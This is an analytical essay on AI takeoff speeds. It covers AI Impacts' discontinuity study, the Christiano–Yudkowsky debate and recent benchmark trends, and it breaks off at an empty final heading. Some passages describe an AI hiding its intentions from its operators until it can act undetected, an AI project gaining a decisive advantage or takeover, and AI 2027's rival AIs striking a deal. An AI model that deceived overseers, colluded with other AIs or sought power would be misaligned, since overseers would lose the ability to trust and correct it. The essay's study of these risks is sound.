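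In a more elaborate version, finding a good AI design takes far more computation than training one system, and training takes far more than running it, so whoever finds the design will have enough hardware to run vast numbers of copies. AI Impacts gave the same answer but was less sure it had understood the strongest form of the argument.

The reply about copying is the most successful in the essay, but it depends on earlier software having done nearly the same job. If AI systems can do 95 percent of a job and need a person for the rest, the number of people limits how much work gets done. An AI that could do the last 5 percent would remove that limit, and copies of it would then replace human workers, who can't be copied.

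### Starting high and uneven skills

AI might also start at a high level in something so new that it has no past trend. The first roller coaster, for instance, raised "most joy caused by a roller coaster" from zero to some positive amount. Aeroplanes started out forty feet wide, and nobody had to build tiny ones first. AI Impacts replied that if a new ability is important, some older and broader measure will probably jump as well. For example, an AI that suddenly transformed the economy would also cause a jump in people's ability to turn resources into profit, which has been improving for centuries.

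The reasoning is sound, but it again raises the question of how often the broader measures jump. In 2018 AI Impacts thought it unlikely that any technology starts high on an interesting measure, and only one of the discontinuities it had documented, nuclear weapons, seemed to involve a very important technology. By 2020 the trend study also included the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Both were early forms of valuable technologies, and both jumped far ahead on a measure that ships had been improving slowly. AI Impacts had said it would find the argument more compelling if valuable technologies tended to start high or cause discontinuities. A few cases from a sample that AI Impacts called heavily skewed towards jumps don't establish a tendency, but they show that the original reply was too confident.

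The essay discussed AlphaZero, a single DeepMind system that learned to play several board games at a very high level, as a possible jump in AI progress. AI Impacts hadn't investigated whether it was a discontinuity, or whether anyone had been trying to build a single system that played many games. The group argued that one discontinuity among many areas of AI research wouldn't make another much more likely. But if recent AI had jumped at least once on a measure people were already working on, the group would take that as a sign that the popular expectation of jumps was well founded, even without good explicit arguments for it.

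In a later discussion transcribed by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano told Yudkowsky he was overestimating the jump made by AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program. Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky had a prediction for a graph of chess program strength over time, and whether the arrival of neural networks would be noticeable on it. Gradualists needed to ask that question about many measures, but the trend study had covered only two in AI.

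The argument from uneven skills is that a machine can't replace people in a job until it matches them on every skill the job requires, and by then it will be far better at some of those skills. When self-driving cars are safe enough to use everywhere, they may be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly. AI Impacts replied that this should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another. Such replacements are common, but large jumps are rare. People can also use a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers do with computer navigation. But the group acknowledged that this doesn't work for every skill. A driver can't use a computer's reaction speed, for example. If AI's biggest advantages are of that kind, combining AI with human workers will delay them, and they will appear together when AI replaces the workers.

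The replies about simple algorithms, copying and uneven skills all rely on the argument that the proposed cause is common and jumps are rare, so the cause can't produce many jumps. This reasoning is valid, but it makes the three replies depend on the same base rate of jumps as the essay's starting point. If that rate is higher than AI Impacts thought in 2018, all four are weaker.

### Why value should change smoothly

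Even if AI improves steadily on technical measures, its usefulness could leap at some threshold, just as boats become far more useful once they can reach the next island. AI Impacts replied with an economic argument. Suppose a gun that fires at just over 500 metres a second is a hundred times more useful than one that fires at just under that speed. A manufacturer can charge a hundred times as much for it, and so will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make it. Someone therefore builds the gun long before it is cheap, which means that speed may jump without a jump in value for money.

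The group called this a theoretical argument and didn't know how well the evidence supported it. The later trend study was consistent with it, since most of the jumps it found were in product features rather than in value. But smooth growth in value for money offers limited reassurance to someone worried about a takeover, since a government at war may gladly pay full price for a bomb thousands of times more powerful than the enemy's.

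AI Impacts also considered the argument that AI going from slightly worse than humans to slightly better might matter more than any other improvement of that size, because humans run the world. The group answered that people vary widely in skill and that machines overtake them at different tasks at different times. It would reconsider if people turned out to differ very little in some mental ability that matters for nearly every task.

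### Christiano's argument from competition

Christiano gave a reason to expect smooth progress that didn't depend on counting past jumps. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse, and that this one would affect the world almost as much, including economic growth and military power.

Profit gives developers a reason to build the worse version. In a passage quoted by Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano imagined a developer who can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. He argued that six months earlier, someone else could almost certainly have justified raising half as much to train an AI that would merely transform the world, and then enjoyed six months of "absurd profits". A large jump requires a big opportunity that investors have neglected, but Christiano expected them to see advanced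 AI coming and invest heavily.

Christiano used the same idea against other arguments for a jump. Some people think AI will improve radically once it becomes universal, meaning able to learn more or less anything given enough time. Christiano thought that if universality is so valuable, designers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it as soon as they can, so the first universal systems will be slow and weak. He also thought powerful AI may spread through the economy much faster than current AI does, but only after AI that spreads at an intermediate speed.

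AI Impacts had asked whether anything about AI sets it apart from other technologies, while Christiano asked why nobody would have built the earlier version. His question is harder to avoid, because anyone who predicts a jump has to explain what stopped the competitors. He also appealed to history, saying that his argument had a great track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He said he would be largely persuaded if the arguments for a jump in AI were anywhere near as strong as the physical reasons for the jump in nuclear weapons. But he gave no frequencies, and his case would be much the same whether the trend study had found five large jumps or twenty, provided they weren't in measures of value.

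Competition can smooth progress only if several groups have the money and knowledge to build the next system and customers want the intermediate ones. The case also relies heavily on the premise that a slightly worse AI would have almost as much impact, which Yudkowsky rejected. He thought an AI could contain 95 percent of the necessary technology and have less than 10 percent of the effect.

Christiano called his view "slow takeoff", but the name is misleading because he meant growth much faster than today's. He defined it as a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, while at 3 percent, roughly the present rate in his essay, doubling takes more than twenty years. He expected earlier AI to have already transformed the world by the time advanced AI arrived.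 Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that the slower a takeoff people expect, the more they should work on the ability to steer governments and companies, and the less on getting every technical detail right in advance.

### Testing the definition on world output

In a later analysis with Kokotajlo as corresponding author, AI Impacts checked whether the world economy had ever grown in a way that would fail Christiano's test. The researchers took estimates of world output from Wikipedia and, for each doubling, looked for an earlier one that had taken no more than four times as long. They found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, and no earlier doubling had taken 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and apparently no earlier doubling had taken 24,000 years or less.

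The second exception is less certain because there are few estimates for that period. The researchers calculated that a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years at the pace of growth just before it. In May 2020 they added a note that their spreadsheet was temporarily wrong.

The result supports Christiano's view for the last five thousand years, when every doubling of the economy followed a slower one. But the less certain exception roughly coincides with the start of agriculture, which changed how people produced almost everything. The modern record is reassuring for someone who expects AI to be one more industrial technology, but the only relevant precedent for a change as deep as farming is this exception, which rests on poor data and counts against his view.

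### How other researchers used the history

Martin's 2020 essay is the clearest example of work that builds on the trend study. He gave two reasons why some technologies jump. Sometimes so few people are working on a problem that one group can make several breakthroughs before anyone else notices, as the Wright brothers did with powered flight. Sometimes a technology doesn't work at all until every piece is in place, as with nuclear weapons. Guns, by contrast, improved gradually from weapons that were in some ways worse than crossbows. AI will attract too much investment for the first reason to apply, so it would jump only if intelligence, like a nuclear chain reaction, doesn't work until every piece is in place.

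He cited AI Impacts as confirming that jumps usually happen where basic physical facts imply them, such as a switch to a new way of travelling or sending messages. That fits nuclear weapons, the telegraph and the first Atlantic flight, but not the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the Paris Gun or the George Washington Bridge, where somebody decided to build something far bigger or more extreme than before. Those are four of the ten events behind the large robust discontinuities, and they suggest a third cause, a sponsor willing to pay for a large jump, which could apply to AI.

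Martin thought the history of technology created a presumption of smooth progress, but not one strong enough to place a "colossal burden of proof" on people who predict a jump. He rejected a jump in AI because he found the particular arguments for one weak. He thought the remaining disagreement was about the nature of intelligence and would be hard to settle. For example, he worried that an AI that suddenly gained a human-like understanding of language could read every existing book, a possibility that data on past technologies can't rule out.

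Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a newsletter summarizing work in the field, made less use of the trend study. He covered an attempt to separate three things people mean by a discontinuity: a sharp break from a past trend, a steep rate of progress, and a short span of calendar time. He cited AI Impacts as an example of research on the first. His summary of Martin's essay stressed that both camps expect extremely rapid progress once AI reaches human level and disagree mainly about what comes before, though he still thought the disagreement was important.

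In an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts staff, Shah gave a very rough 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further effort from those then most concerned about the long-term future. His main reason was that gradual development would let researchers notice and correct problems. This reasoning depends on progress being smooth, but not on any particular estimate of how often technologies jump.

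In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere came closest to relying on history alone, but he still used his own judgment about AI to triple the rate he had taken from past technologies.

Later work on takeoff shows that AI progress could be fast even without a jump. Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* discusses a model by Tom Davidson that forecasts AI progress mainly from growth in computing. Davidson predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20 percent of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The blog compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, whose slope has no sudden steps. A low base rate of jumps can justify forecasting continuous progress, but estimating its speed requires other evidence.

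## The case that past technologies are a poor guide to AI

Someone can accept everything in the trend study and still expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Yudkowsky made the fullest case for expecting one in autumn 2021, in written conversations with Christiano that MIRI later released as transcripts. Shah, Ngo and several others joined in, including Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI and mostly argued his side.

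### What Yudkowsky compares AI to

Yudkowsky groups artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, with humans and natural selection, saying the three "form an obvious set with each other". The set is too small and varied to estimate frequencies from, so he uses it to learn what kinds of mind are possible. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but those brains can also build nuclear reactors. Chimpanzee brains have most of the same features, yet chimpanzees have had far less than a tenth of humans' effect on the world.

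Yudkowsky thought Christiano's reply, that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, missed the point. He argued that humans prove a small change to a brain can open up a huge range of abilities at once. Designs like that exist whatever evolution was selecting for, and AI developers might come across one before they have built anything nearly as good.

He also disputed the premise that a slightly worse AI would have almost as much effect, saying he had trouble thinking of a clear case in which it held. He knew of no company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's value, and no currency that came out a year before Bitcoin, lacked one of its ideas and carried a tenth of the transactions. But his examples are extreme winners in markets that reward the leader disproportionately, so they exaggerate the usual gap. Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part, said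 data on incomes, market shares and innovation suggest that leaders in a new technology are months to a few years ahead of their followers.

Christiano's argument from competition also depends on investors knowing which projects to fund, and Yudkowsky thought they often don't. When AlphaGo appeared, companies were spending billions on better software, but no other team of about 15 people was using a big company's computers to build a similar Go program. He could imagine a trillion dollars going into AI while the decisive system came from a strange prototype outside the mainstream. Christiano replied that jumps like AlphaGo happen when a large laboratory takes over from lone programmers, and that even those jumps amount to only a few years of progress. He expected trillions to have been spent on AI research by the time AI mattered, which would leave no opportunities for such jumps.

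### How the trend study came up

Participants in the two conversations that deal most directly with takeoff and technological forecasting argue about the kind of evidence AI Impacts gathered, though none of them names the organization. Bensinger imagined aliens telling someone in 1800 that new physics would one day allow a bomb that could destroy a city. To guess whether such a bomb might destroy the whole Earth, he said, the person should think about physics, and "the history of boat and building sizes is a negligible input". Ships and buildings were among AI Impacts' trends, so he probably had that research in mind. He also compared the gradualists to a customer in a bookshop who worries that the shop may not have the book he wants because most shops don't sell books.

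Yudkowsky endorsed both remarks with a "+1" and later said that he does not "appeal much to supposed outside viewing or base rates". This is as close as he came to answering the study in these exchanges. He didn't challenge any of its numbers, because he didn't think they were relevant to the question.

Shah defended base rates as a starting point for someone who lacks details. Suppose a machine that generates random sentences produces "Alice has a fake skeleton hidden inside her home", and all we know about Alice is that she lives in the United States. We should give the claim a probability below 10 percent, even though our only evidence is about other people's homes. If we learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween, we should raise that probability a lot. Shah started with about a 5 percent chance that AI would arrive with a sudden large effect, supposing that one technology in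 20 had done so. He would have raised the probability for a bomb that used entirely new physics. He saw nothing comparable in AI, because he didn't see why the human brain was a different kind of thing from existing neural networks.

Shah's figure of one in 20 was an illustration, not a result from the trend study, which found large robust jumps in 12 of 38 trends.

Ngo agreed with Bensinger that facts about intelligence should count for more than facts about steam engines. But he thought history could still show how rarely people make great leaps of insight, and how often they overestimate the difference between a new technology and the old one. Bensinger answered that neither point would help much in estimating the power of a nuclear bomb. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, also worried about setting base rates aside. If he gave a sudden jump in AI more than a 5 percent chance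 because it sounded plausible on its own terms, he didn't know how to avoid giving the same chance to every startup with a plausible plan to revolutionize its industry, though most such plans fail.

Both sides have a point, because base rates matter less the more one knows about the particular case, and the two sides assume different amounts of knowledge. Bensinger thought that knowing AGI would do what human minds do was already enough to set base rates aside, while Shah thought he could infer very little from it.

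### AI can improve itself

None of the 38 trends concerns a technology that does its own research. Yudkowsky pointed out that even humans have never been able to read their own source code, copy themselves and test changes on the copies. So the study can't show how often such a technology takes off, and gradualists have to answer the objection without relying on the study.

Christiano asked when AI would overtake human researchers. He expected AI to become steadily more useful until people and AI together were making progress twice as fast as people could alone. The next doubling of speed might take six months and the one after that three. He thought AI should take over most of the work when it is about as fast as the humans, and he asked why anyone would expect this to happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than while doubling still took a year.

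He didn't think AI would suddenly acquire the ability to improve itself. He claimed that after the equivalent of five years' work by one engineer, even GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could eventually improve itself without limit if somebody kept its computers running, though it might need billions of years. On this view, what matters is when AI improves faster than human civilization does.

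Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress as a whole, and asked what the vertical axis of a graph of that progress would be.

In Christiano's picture, progress is smooth but fast. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole process is over within two years without any break in the trend, unless something runs short. He made one exception, and thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or couldn't, and then started when it was already very capable.

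### Smooth measures can hide sudden changes

The two sides argued about GPT-3 as a concrete example. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next word, had been falling for years. In the comments on one of the conversations, the forecaster Matthew Barnett used a graph to show that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of that trend on a standard collection of text. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the graph left out everything that made GPT-3 important, such as its ability to learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. He asked who had used the perplexity trend in 2018 to predict that ability.

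Barnett answered that people on Christiano's side hadn't predicted the opposite either. He found it a little suspicious that the thing said to jump was always something nobody could measure. He expected most abilities to follow perplexity fairly smoothly, with a few exceptions such as arithmetic.

Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that can hide 95 percent of what its actions mean from the people running it. If it wants to avoid getting caught, it will do nothing suspicious until it can hide everything, and then it can act. An increase of a few percentage points in its ability would completely change its behaviour. He also expected no warning from economic statistics. He thought regulation and bureaucracy would keep most of AI's benefits out of the economy, so world output would grow at its usual pace until everybody died.

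The trend study gives this objection some support. Somebody tracking only explosive power per dollar in 1945 could have missed nuclear weapons, and most of the jumps the study found were in single features of a product. Gradualists are reassured that a product's overall value tends to improve smoothly, but an AI takeover might depend on a single feature.

Christiano replied that he would happily make predictions about money, benchmarks or anything else Yudkowsky named. If those were the wrong measures, Yudkowsky should propose better ones in advance. Otherwise Yudkowsky could count every surprise in his favour without risking being wrong. This is a fair complaint, and Yudkowsky partly accepted it. But he expected fairly ordinary progress until shortly before the end of the world, so his view offered few chances to win a bet in time to collect.

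Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found one disagreement in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal by the end of 2025 at 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard by solving five of the six problems. They failed on the last and hardest, which Christiano had given an AI a 4 percent chance of solving. The medal is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's forecasting, by a factor of about two, and it concerns how fast AI learned mathematics more than whether it could suddenly take over.

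### Years are the wrong unit

A reader of Grace's 2020 announcement saw a problem with measuring jumps in years, because many technologies now improve so quickly that getting a century ahead of the trend is nearly impossible. The reader suggested measuring jumps against the general pace of technological progress instead, and suspected that AlexNet would then count as one.

The effect is very large. The table shows how big an improvement on an exponential trend would have to be to count as a discontinuity if it came right after the previous record.

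| Time the trend takes to double | Needed for 10 years | Needed for 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 1.4% better | 15% better |
| 50 years | 15% better | 4 times better |
| 10 years | 2 times better | about 1,000 times better |
| 2 years | 32 times better | about a million billion times better |

Explosives before 1945 were close to the table's top row, while the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years for decades, belongs in the bottom row. A medieval gunpowder maker could in principle have produced a large discontinuity with a 15 percent improvement, but a chip designer could not. Grace reported that seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960. Nine events are too few to establish a decline, but measuring discontinuities in years of previous progress would produce one even if inventors were making leaps as often as before.

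A gradualist can reply that if measuring jumps in years understates recent ones, it also overstates old ones, and that Grace's robustness test was meant to weed out the old cases that didn't look remarkable. AI Impacts also used years for a reason: it wanted to know how far behind a jump would leave everybody else. In a field where performance doubles every two years, rivals who keep up their usual pace can match a 32-fold jump in ten years.

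Even when AI Impacts measured a jump correctly, its size in years is a poor guide to how long the leader stayed ahead, because rivals usually move faster than the old trend once they have seen that something is possible. By AI Impacts' measure, nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend, yet the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the United States did. The objection is right that recent jumps are scarce, but it doesn't mention this problem. A measure of general technological progress would get around the scarcity if anybody had one, but it wouldn't show how long a leader stays ahead.

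### The count is high enough to support the other side

Sempere made this objection in the comments on the forecasting conversation. He wrote that people kept mentioning a 5 percent rate of big discontinuities, but he had found them in 24 percent of the 50 technologies on his list.

Shah thought 24 percent was a reasonable probability for a big jump at some point in a technology's history, but the dispute about AI concerns a jump at one particular point, around human level. If a jump were equally likely to fall in any of five stretches of a technology's development, 24 percent overall would mean about 5 percent for each. Shah's estimate for AI was lower still, because AI researchers had been at work for 60 years and had presumably made many of the easy discoveries, and because nobody could point to a physical reason for a jump, as someone might have for nuclear weapons. The jump Yudkowsky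 expected was also far bigger than most on Sempere's list.

Shah then went through Sempere's 12 big cases, checking several against AI Impacts' findings. He set aside powered flight because few people had been working on it and the first aeroplane had little practical effect. He set aside petroleum because the use of any better technology rises sharply when it replaces a worse one. He accepted nuclear weapons and printing, thought rockets and aluminium probably belonged, and partly agreed about spaceflight. That makes four or five technologies out of 50, or 8 to 10 percent, which is almost exactly the share that Sempere had guessed would survive closer study. Shah admitted that he knew very little about most of these fields, so the agreement may be luck.

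The weak step in his argument is spreading the chance of a jump evenly. Jumps may be more common early in a technology's development than later. The first aeroplane that could fly more than a few kilometres was a great advance on earlier ones, whereas each year's airliners are slightly better than the last. If AGI begins a new technology, a jump is most likely where Yudkowsky expects it, but if AGI is a late stage of the neural networks people already use, the jump has probably already happened. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, summed up the two positions in much this way. In his summary, Yudkowsky thinks AI's Wright brothers have yet to fly, while Christiano thinks they flew in 2012 with AlexNet and engineers have since been slowly making aeroplanes useful.

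AI Impacts' count of discontinuities helps Yudkowsky's side, but by less than it seems. With that count, a 1 or 2 percent chance that AI will jump is hard to defend, but so is near certainty, and Yudkowsky never tried to use the count to justify that. Bensinger said he would understand someone who gave Yudkowsky's kind of future a 25 percent chance and thought 90 percent was crazy. He was puzzled that people could confidently put it at 5 percent merely because AI was a competitive industry.

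### Three meanings of discontinuity

Part of the disagreement is over the word "discontinuity", which people have used to mean a break from the past trend, a fast rate of progress, or a short period of calendar time. AI Impacts measured only breaks from trend, so doublings that take 12 months, then six, then three would not count as a discontinuity.

The distinction matters because people fear discontinuities for several reasons, and these don't all depend on the same thing. One is lack of warning. A break some way below human level might help, since it could frighten people into acting, and slow, steady progress could be worse if everyone got used to each new system. Another fear is having too little time to correct mistakes. That depends mainly on how many months or years progress takes, although researchers with nearly human-level AI to help them might get a great deal done in a few months.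 A third fear is that a single company or government could pull far ahead. This could happen after a break, but it could also happen without one if progress were quick enough and the company or government could keep its work secret for a few months.

Separating the meanings resolves the disagreement about whether past progress was smooth. Christiano suggested that progress might always have been somewhat lumpy, and that he was calling it "pretty smooth" while Yudkowsky called the same thing "pretty lumpy". The distinction also removes the apparent conflict between the trend study and forecasts of a very fast takeoff. But no choice of terms will resolve the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky about earlier systems. Christiano held that some earlier system will be able to do almost as well whatever the first world-ending AI can do, and Yudkowsky denied it.

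### Daniel Kokotajlo and the gradual takeover

Kokotajlo, one of the trend study's main authors, was worried about AI even without a discontinuity. In 2019, while the study was under way, he argued that if the future was like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, as Christiano had forecast, there was still at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project would be able to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world.

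He argued that during the Industrial Revolution, a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's might well have been able to conquer them. If progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be as large, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be. Secret projects have held leads of that length before. The leader could gain this advantage even if progress were perfectly smooth, because the advantage depends on how much progress happens in the time it takes others to catch up.

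Kokotajlo's historical evidence for this came more from conquest than from invention. In 2020 he wrote about Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He concluded that a small force can occasionally take over a large region even when its advantage in technology and cunning is not enormous. Disease and local allies contributed much to the conquests in the Americas, though epidemics don't explain the Portuguese victories. A more serious problem is that he chose three famous successes. Many small expeditions failed, and his cases can't show how often such conquests succeed, just as a list of striking inventions can't show how often technology jumps.

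The argument also depends on leads lasting about as long as they used to. If AI speeds up spying and copying along with everything else, a three-year lead might shrink to a few months, and the advantage would be no greater than in the past.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, puts both ideas into a story. In under two years, AI raises the pace of research at the leading American company from 1.5 to 50 times normal, in a series of steps. The company's Chinese rival steals one of its models and stays about two months behind. In both of the scenario's endings, the American AI makes a deal with the Chinese one. At 50 times the normal pace, a two-month lead equals about eight years of ordinary progress, well short of the 30 years Kokotajlo had reasoned from in 2019.

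## Whether AI progress has been smooth since 2020

The two AI trends in AI Impacts' study ended in 2012 and 2018. Since then, several organizations have begun scoring each important model as it comes out. The broadest index of those scores shows no jump equal to ten years of progress by AI Impacts' method. But AI tests go out of date so quickly that they could hardly show one.

### The step of September 2024

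Yudkowsky had asked what the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress would be. One answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The index combines scores on many benchmarks, standard tests for AI systems, into one number so that people can compare models released years apart. The number means little by itself, since Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

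The best candidate for a jump came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview. They were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's table of September 2026 has these scores:

| Model | Released | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.19 | 120.78 to 130.06 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 | fixed |
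| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.64 | 132.97 to 138.02 |

The arithmetic that follows is neither Epoch's nor AI Impacts', though it uses AI Impacts' formula. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score rose 3.81 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 points a year. The model o1-mini added 6.64 points in the next 0.23 years:

6.64 ÷ 3.0 − 0.23 ≈ 2.0 years

o1-mini arrived about two years early, far short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. The figure is 1.7 years using Epoch's previous table, which lists GPT-4 at 125.80 and o1-mini at 136.43.

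The uncertainty in GPT-4's score affects the result more than the choice of table does. If the true score were 129.2, near the top of its interval, the earlier rate would be 0.63 points a year and the same step would count as a ten-year discontinuity. With a score at the bottom of the interval, o1-mini would be about eight months early.

The jump is smaller when estimated from more models. Epoch draws one line through ten record-setting models without reasoning and another through 13 record-setting models with reasoning. On the day o1-mini came out, the lines are 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the older rate of 6 points a year. This estimate relies on hindsight, since some models on the first line came out after o1-mini.

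### Why ten years is too high a bar

Epoch's best score rose from 130 in June 2024 to 162.5 in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. If Epoch had tested nothing in between and the whole gain had appeared as a single step, Claude Fable 5 would have been 8.9 years ahead of a trend of 3.0 points a year, which still would not count as a discontinuity.

Single benchmarks are worse for detecting discontinuities. According to Epoch AI, they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the top models score about as high as the test allows. A ten-year jump from a straight-line trend requires a gain of more than ten times the annual rate. If the best score on a 100-point test has been rising by 10 points a year, such a jump would have to be more than 100 points, which is impossible on that test.

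A new benchmark may have no earlier rate of progress to compare against. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI agent in unfamiliar environments, where it has to work out its goal and how to reach it. The ARC Prize foundation released the test in March 2026 and put the best score at that time at 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

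AI Impacts' method measures a jump against the trend before it, so it can't measure the jump from 0.5 to 30 percent, which had no earlier trend. It can measure the next jump only if four months of progress count as the trend. At that trend's rate of about 7.4 points a month, GPT-6 Astra's score came three months early.

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 percent when ARC Prize connected it to the test through different software, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The 62.7 percent score comes from the standard software and is fairer to compare with earlier models, because the difference between 99.9 percent and March's 0.5 percent is partly due to the change in software.

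Steady progress in general ability can produce leaps like these. Epoch models the expected score on a benchmark as an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test and a is how steep the curve is. If a is 0.5 and ability rises steadily by 14 points in a year, from 7 below the test's difficulty to 7 above, the expected score goes from 3 percent to 97 percent. At 6 points a year, the same rise takes more than two years. A benchmark score that rises this much within months therefore isn't good evidence of a jump in ability, though it may well be a jump in something that matters to the model's users.

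### Faster growth since 2024

AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI fitted two lines to the best scores from December 2021 to December 2025 and found that growth rose from about 8 to 15 points a year. The best estimate for when the change happened was April 2024, but the 90 percent interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Because Epoch required the two lines to meet, this analysis could detect a change in the growth rate but not a sudden jump in scores.

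A later test, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), allowed for both. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and checked how well each predicted the next six months. On three measures, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. That looks like a small jump followed by faster growth. But on each individual measure, some of the other accelerating curves also did well, so it's unclear whether progress jumped or only sped up.

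The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can easily train models on the results.

One of those three is the time horizon calculated by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In METR data that Epoch published, the horizon is about 5 minutes for GPT-4, 22 minutes for o1-preview 18 months later, and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It doubled about every nine months between GPT-4 and o1-preview, and about every four months between o1-preview and Claude Opus 4.5. The step that stands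 out on Epoch's index does not appear in the METR data, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached 19 minutes and o1-preview was about on trend.

METR's tests also have an upper limit. In May 2026, on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR called values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. The tests therefore can't distinguish a small increase beyond 16 hours from an enormous one, and could miss the kind of jump in dispute.

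METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But the difficulty of the longest tasks is based on estimates of how long people would take.

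In 2020 Grace noticed that sharp changes in the pace of progress usually accompany discontinuities. Some of the changes AI Impacts recorded were far larger than the change in AI's pace. Airspeed records went from rising 16 miles an hour each year to 129, and land speed records from 1.8 to 164. The closest match to AI is book production, whose doubling time fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press.

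AI loosely fits Grace's pattern. The pace of progress changed, but on the central estimates any jump in 2024 was worth at most two years of progress, which is below AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity. Still, a forecaster who followed her suggestion to expect fast progress to continue after a jump would have done well, because the best score on Epoch's index kept rising by about 14 points a year until at least June 2026.

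### Crashing waves and rising tides

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether AI goes quickly from failing at a kind of work to succeeding at it, or improves gradually at many kinds at once. It comes from MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing.

The case for crashing waves starts with jobs that have many steps. If a job has ten steps and each must go right, a model that gets 80 percent of steps right finishes the job 11 percent of the time, and one that gets 95 percent right finishes it 60 percent of the time. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore look sudden to the person who does the job.

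To find out how common this is, the researchers gave 41 language models text-based tasks drawn from a US government list of what workers do. People with experience of the work gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

Success rates fell only slowly as tasks got longer, dropping about 6.6 percentage points from the average of 60 percent when a task was ten times as long. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Quarterly estimates stayed close to a steady trend, even though reasoning models arrived in the middle of the period.

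METR's results look more like waves. When Mertens and colleagues reanalysed them, success fell about four times as steeply with task length. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed this, and errors in estimating task length would have to be implausibly large to explain it. The researchers think the kind of task matters more, because METR used research and software problems, which often have a definite right answer, while most office work can be done acceptably in many ways.

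The choice of measure again changes how fast progress looks. In the MIT data, the same improvement appears as a failure rate that halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, or as a doubling every 2.7 months in the length of task that models complete at a given success rate. When success barely depends on task length, a slight improvement greatly increases that length, so Mertens and colleagues prefer to report the success rate.

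Their evidence is strong for short written work and weaker for anything else. Each prompt contained all the information needed, the models were told to stay under 700 words, and no task required them to use files or software over several hours. A system that could take over a company would need abilities this study did not test. The study also tests something different from the trend study, since a steep curve can move forward at a steady pace.

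Neither Epoch's analyses nor the MIT group's discussion of earlier research mentions AI Impacts. They address its question with methods of their own.

### Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

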